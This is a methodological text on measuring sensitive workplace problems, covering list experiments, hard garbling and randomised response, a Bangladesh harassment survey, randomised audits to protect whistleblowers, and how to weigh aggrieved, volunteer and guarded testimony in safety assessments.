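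In a list experiment, the assessor randomly splits the staff into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I have worked a night shift this year", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group reads the same four plus the sensitive one, about signing falsely. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of the second group have signed falsely. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that they have signed falsely, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person.

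In hard garbling, the survey system adds the noise. The employee answers "yes" or "no", and the system records every "yes" unchanged but randomly switches some of the "no" answers to "yes". If it switches 20% of the "no" answers and 36% of the records show a complaint, the share of employees who meant to complain is (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 20%.

Boudreau and colleagues prefer hard garbling for repeated use inside an organisation because the other two designs rely on employees to follow instructions. A technician who has done nothing wrong may refuse to say "yes" just because a spinner landed on it. If enough people like her refuse, the remaining "yes" answers come mostly from people with something to report, who then lose their deniability. Managers can defeat a list experiment by telling staff to give the smallest plausible number. With hard garbling, complaints appear in the records even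 if everybody answers "no". But employees have to trust the assessor to run hard garbling as described, whereas they can see the spinner.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

The garment worker survey that tested removing team identifiers was mainly a test of hard garbling. Interviewers phoned workers from two plants outside working hours, when they could talk privately. They read out a list of actions, such as hitting or slapping, and asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of them in the past year. Workers gave one answer for the whole list, without saying which actions had occurred.

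The researchers randomly assigned workers to either direct questions or hard garbling. Interviewers told the hard garbling group that the system would record at least one in every five responses as "yes", so nobody who complained would be the only one.

| Type of harassment | Reported under ordinary direct questioning | Increase from hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
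| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment therefore rose almost fourfold. The researchers' December 2024 slides give nearly the same effects but with larger margins of error, putting the increase in reported sexual harassment between about 1 and 9 points.

The workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so confusion might have produced some of the extra complaints. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of them as having answered "no", the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points. They also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups said "yes" about equally often, which suggests that the garbling itself produced the increases, rather than a general feeling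 that the survey was safe.

Some workers first chatted with the interviewer about family and hobbies. This had no clear effect overall, but it may have made men less forthcoming, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

Nobody knew the true rate of harassment, and the analysis assumes that workers don't make false complaints. The method also depends on careful interviewers. One didn't follow the procedure for entering answers, so the researchers had to discard that person's 101 interviews.

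The biggest drawback of garbling for a safety culture assessor is that it prevents follow-up questions. The researchers could ask workers who reported harassment in the direct group whether they had also told the company, but they couldn't ask this in the garbled group.

The results helped the employer choose a remedy. The researchers estimated that on 72% of teams, a supervisor had threatened at least one worker. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, they advised the employer that changing managers' behaviour might cost less than dismissing every offender.

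### What deniability costs in precision

Noise makes estimates less precise, which matters because most safety assessments are small. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. With 40 respondents and a true rate of 20%, truthful answers to a direct question have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40), or about 6 percentage points. In Warner's design, with p at 0.75, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) ÷ 0.5, or about 15 points.

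| Design, with 40 respondents | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Direct question, answered truthfully | 6 points |
| Hard garbling, with exactly eight answers set to "yes" in advance | 7 points |
| Hard garbling, with a separate 20% chance for each answer | 9 points |
| Warner's spinner, p = 0.75 | 15 points |
| List experiment, 20 people in each group | 33 points |

The figure for the list experiment assumes that the count of harmless statements has a standard deviation of one.

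The assessor using the spinner could easily get an estimate of 5% or 35%, and would get one below zero about 6% of the time. The assessor would need about 228 respondents, more than half of a 400-person firm, to match the precision of 40 truthful direct answers.

Fixing the number of garbled answers in advance, as the Bangladesh team did with two in every ten, makes the estimate more precise because the assessor knows how much noise to subtract. However, it protects employees less if the records leak. A manager who sees five complaints from a crew and knows that the system created exactly two of them can work out that at least three are real.

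Direct questions can still be the better choice when some people lie. Suppose that, when asked directly, half of the employees who falsely signed deny having done so. The estimate then averages 10% instead of 20%, and its typical error, from lies and chance together, is about 11 points, compared with 15 for the spinner. The spinner is more accurate only if there are more than about 80 respondents and everyone follows the instructions. In Warner's calculations, which assume full cooperation and 1,000 respondents, the spinner is often much more accurate than direct questions. With 40 respondents, hard garbling would be more accurate than direct questions with this much lying, if it led everyone to answer honestly.

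### When these designs fail

People don't always cooperate with randomised response. In nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found that it sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones (*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*). Respondents worried that others would take an innocent answer for an admission. The problem disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour as socially desirable, and a simple change to the design reduced it.

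The valve crew example shows how an estimate can fall below zero. Of the 40 people, 32 have never signed falsely, and the spinner should lead about eight of them to say "yes". If four of those eight say "no" instead, the estimate falls from 20% to zero. If all eight say "no", it falls to minus 20%.

Other failures are harder to spot because the results look plausible. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the crosswise model, a variant without a spinner. Respondents read a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday falls in January or February, and report only whether their two answers are the same. The survey, given to members of a German online panel, included two conditions that almost nobody there has. The crosswise model estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had suffered from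 Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Direct questions gave practically zero for both.

Careless answers may be part of the reason. In both this design and Warner's, someone who answers at random adds half as much to the estimate as a guilty person does, so 16% of people answering at random would be enough to produce a false 8%. Höglinger and Diekmann found several possible causes, including rushing through the instructions, but none explained the whole error.

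Researchers had often assumed that higher estimates reflected more honest answers, but these results make that assumption hard to justify. Wolter and Diekmann extended the investigation to list experiments in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*. The Bangladesh results rest partly on the same assumption, although respondents have fewer instructions to get wrong with hard garbling.

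Randomised response has also had successes. In the referendum study, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro found that it performed better than direct questions. But an estimate can match a known total even if some individuals answered incorrectly. When Höglinger and Diekmann checked answers about school qualifications against earlier data, 7% of people without the trait appeared to have it, yet errors in the other direction cancelled these out, so the overall estimate was about right.

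An assessor can use the same test by including a question to which everyone's true answer is "no". But in a group of 40 using Warner's spinner, the standard error on that question would be about 14 percentage points, too large to detect a false "yes" rate of 8%. Most assessors would do better to use a short anonymous form with direct questions, and to consider hard garbling when they can survey several hundred people who have reason to trust the assessor.

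### Following up without exposing the source

Assessors can also expose an employee by acting on what she told them. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that even if a company never sees a report, it sees the audit that follows. They consider this especially serious at AI developers, where employees are likely to notice many risks before anyone outside does. If an evaluator interviews three people from a team on Monday and asks for its test logs on Tuesday, the director can guess that one of the three prompted the request.

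Their remedy is to choose what to audit partly at random, so that any audit might have happened by chance. They measure the protection with a number, δ, which limits how much one report can change the chance of any particular sequence of audits. When δ is 0.1, seeing the audits adds at most five percentage points to even a very well-informed manager's chance of guessing correctly whether someone filed a particular report. An employee who files three reports gets a third of the protection.

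Richter and Kusner prove that following the reports some of the time and otherwise picking a team at random does little better than always picking at random. With ten teams and δ at 0.1, this method would select the most-reported team at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They do better by adding noise to a running count of reports on each team and auditing the team with the highest noisy count. This works well when one team receives many more reports than any other.

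Sixteen interviews won't produce enough reports for that. But an assessor who hears about the valve checks can ask every crew for its March sign-off sheets.

### Testimony shaped by a grievance

Some employees say more than the facts support. If a technician who lost a promotion to a colleague reports eleven missed checks, the report may be accurate, exaggerated or invented.

A grievance weakens an employee's testimony but doesn't make it worthless. Suppose an employee without a grievance would report skipped checks 40% of the time if they happened and 2% of the time if they didn't, while an employee with one would report them 80% and 20% of the time. The first employee's report multiplies the odds that the checks were skipped by 20, and the second's multiplies them by four. An assessor who initially saw a 20% chance that the crew skips checks should raise it to 83% after hearing the first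 report, or to 50% after hearing the second instead. These percentages are invented, but a 50% chance would clearly justify looking at the sign-off sheets.

The assessor should separate what the technician saw from why she thinks it happened. Records may confirm that nobody did the checks, but they probably can't confirm that her foreman was chasing a bonus.

Speaking up can also cause the grievance. Walter Tamosaitis had good reason to be aggrieved in his basement office at Hanford, and an assessor who discounted aggrieved witnesses would have discounted him. People who have suffered reprisal are nearly always aggrieved, so excluding aggrieved witnesses would hide the problem the assessor is looking for. It helps to ask whether the employee raised the safety concern before the quarrel began. An email dated before the quarrel is much better evidence of this than memory.

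Waiting for a second witness also guards against malicious reports, but it can miss many cases. Of the teams in the Bangladesh study where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, an estimated 8% had a second worker who did. The true share may be higher because the researchers interviewed only some members of each team, but a rule requiring two complainants would still have missed most cases. Skipped valve checks usually have more witnesses than harassment does, so if colleagues feel safe enough to back up a report and none do, the lack of support is stronger evidence against it.

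Complaints may also become less reliable once they have consequences. Boudreau and colleagues warn that in the long run workers may start to report well-behaved managers, and bad managers may retaliate more harshly. A rise or fall in complaints would then be hard to interpret. An assessor can limit this problem by not letting anyone use the survey totals to set managers' bonuses.

### Volunteers and people who have left

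Who volunteers for an interview can distort the results as much as what they say. Suppose 40 people in a 400-person firm have a serious safety concern. If half of them volunteer and only 5% of their colleagues do, the assessor meets 38 people, of whom 20 (53%) have a concern, compared with 10% of the whole firm. If fear instead keeps away all but one of the 40, and 10% of the others volunteer, only one of the 37 volunteers has a concern. The assessor can't tell from the interviews alone which of these has happened.

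Random invitations help, but people can still decline. Suppose an assessor invites 60 people at random, 40 attend, and eight of those (20%) report a concern. The figure for all 60 could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 20 absentees would have reported a concern, to 47%, if all of them would have. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require guessing why people stayed away.

Low attendance can also be a sign that employees are holding back. In Bangladesh, 63% of the workers whom the researchers tried to recruit took part, and most of the others never answered the phone. The researchers found little sign that teams with more reported harassment had lower response rates. A safety assessor can similarly compare attendance across crews. If nearly everyone invited from nine crews attends, but only two of the twelve invited from a tenth do, the assessor should find out whether that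 crew was busy or its foreman discouraged people from going.

Former employees' answers need to be analyzed separately from those of current staff. If 5% of current staff and 30% of recent leavers think that managers override safety, interviewing ten of each and averaging the answers gives about 18%, which describes neither group. But leaving out former employees is also misleading. If a company's ten most worried engineers resign, its next round of interviews will sound more positive even if nothing has improved.

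The assessor can learn more by comparing people who left for different reasons. If a dismissed engineer and one who retired on good terms both describe the same shortened safety test, anger over the dismissal probably doesn't explain the account. Both could still have heard the story from the same friend, so the assessor should ask each of them how they know.

### Signs of a guarded answer

Interviewers look for signs that a particular person is holding back, but every such sign has innocent explanations.

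Identical phrases may mean that somebody has briefed the interviewees, but a slogan is very weak evidence of this. If 60% of briefed employees would say "safety is our number one priority", and so would 40% of unbriefed ones because it is on a poster in the canteen, hearing it multiplies the odds of a briefing by only 1.5. Hearing it from ten people adds little, since they have all seen the same poster. It is more suspicious if three people from different teams describe a cancelled test as "a sequencing decision", though that phrase may come from the email that announced the cancellation, which the assessor can ask to see.

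General praise without examples is also weak evidence. An employee who says "they're great about safety here" may be avoiding the subject, or may have had an uneventful year. The assessor should ask when someone last stopped a job and what happened next. If the employee can't give an example, the assessor can check their other answers to see whether they are vague about everything. An employee who describes a dispute over the holiday rota with names and dates, but is vague about product launches, may be guarded about launches or may know little about them.

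Remarks made after the assessor stops taking notes are the strongest of these signs, because they can show directly that the interviewee had more to say. If a technician puts on her coat and adds, "You might want to look at March," she has probably been deciding whether to mention it, though she may have only just remembered it. One such remark is also weak evidence of what her colleagues are withholding. The assessor should ask whether she is willing to have it included, since she may have thought the interview was over.

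*Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) interviewed labour organisers in the US technology industry without recording them, because they risked retaliation from their employers. Not recording probably makes people less guarded, but it also means an assessor can't check later whether two interviewees used exactly the same words.

Even several signs that an employee is holding back aren't strong evidence when they come from one interview, because they can share a different cause. A technician who is shy or speaking her second language may rely on stock phrases, give few examples and relax only when the interviewer closes the notebook. A confident manager with a lot to hide may show none of these signs.
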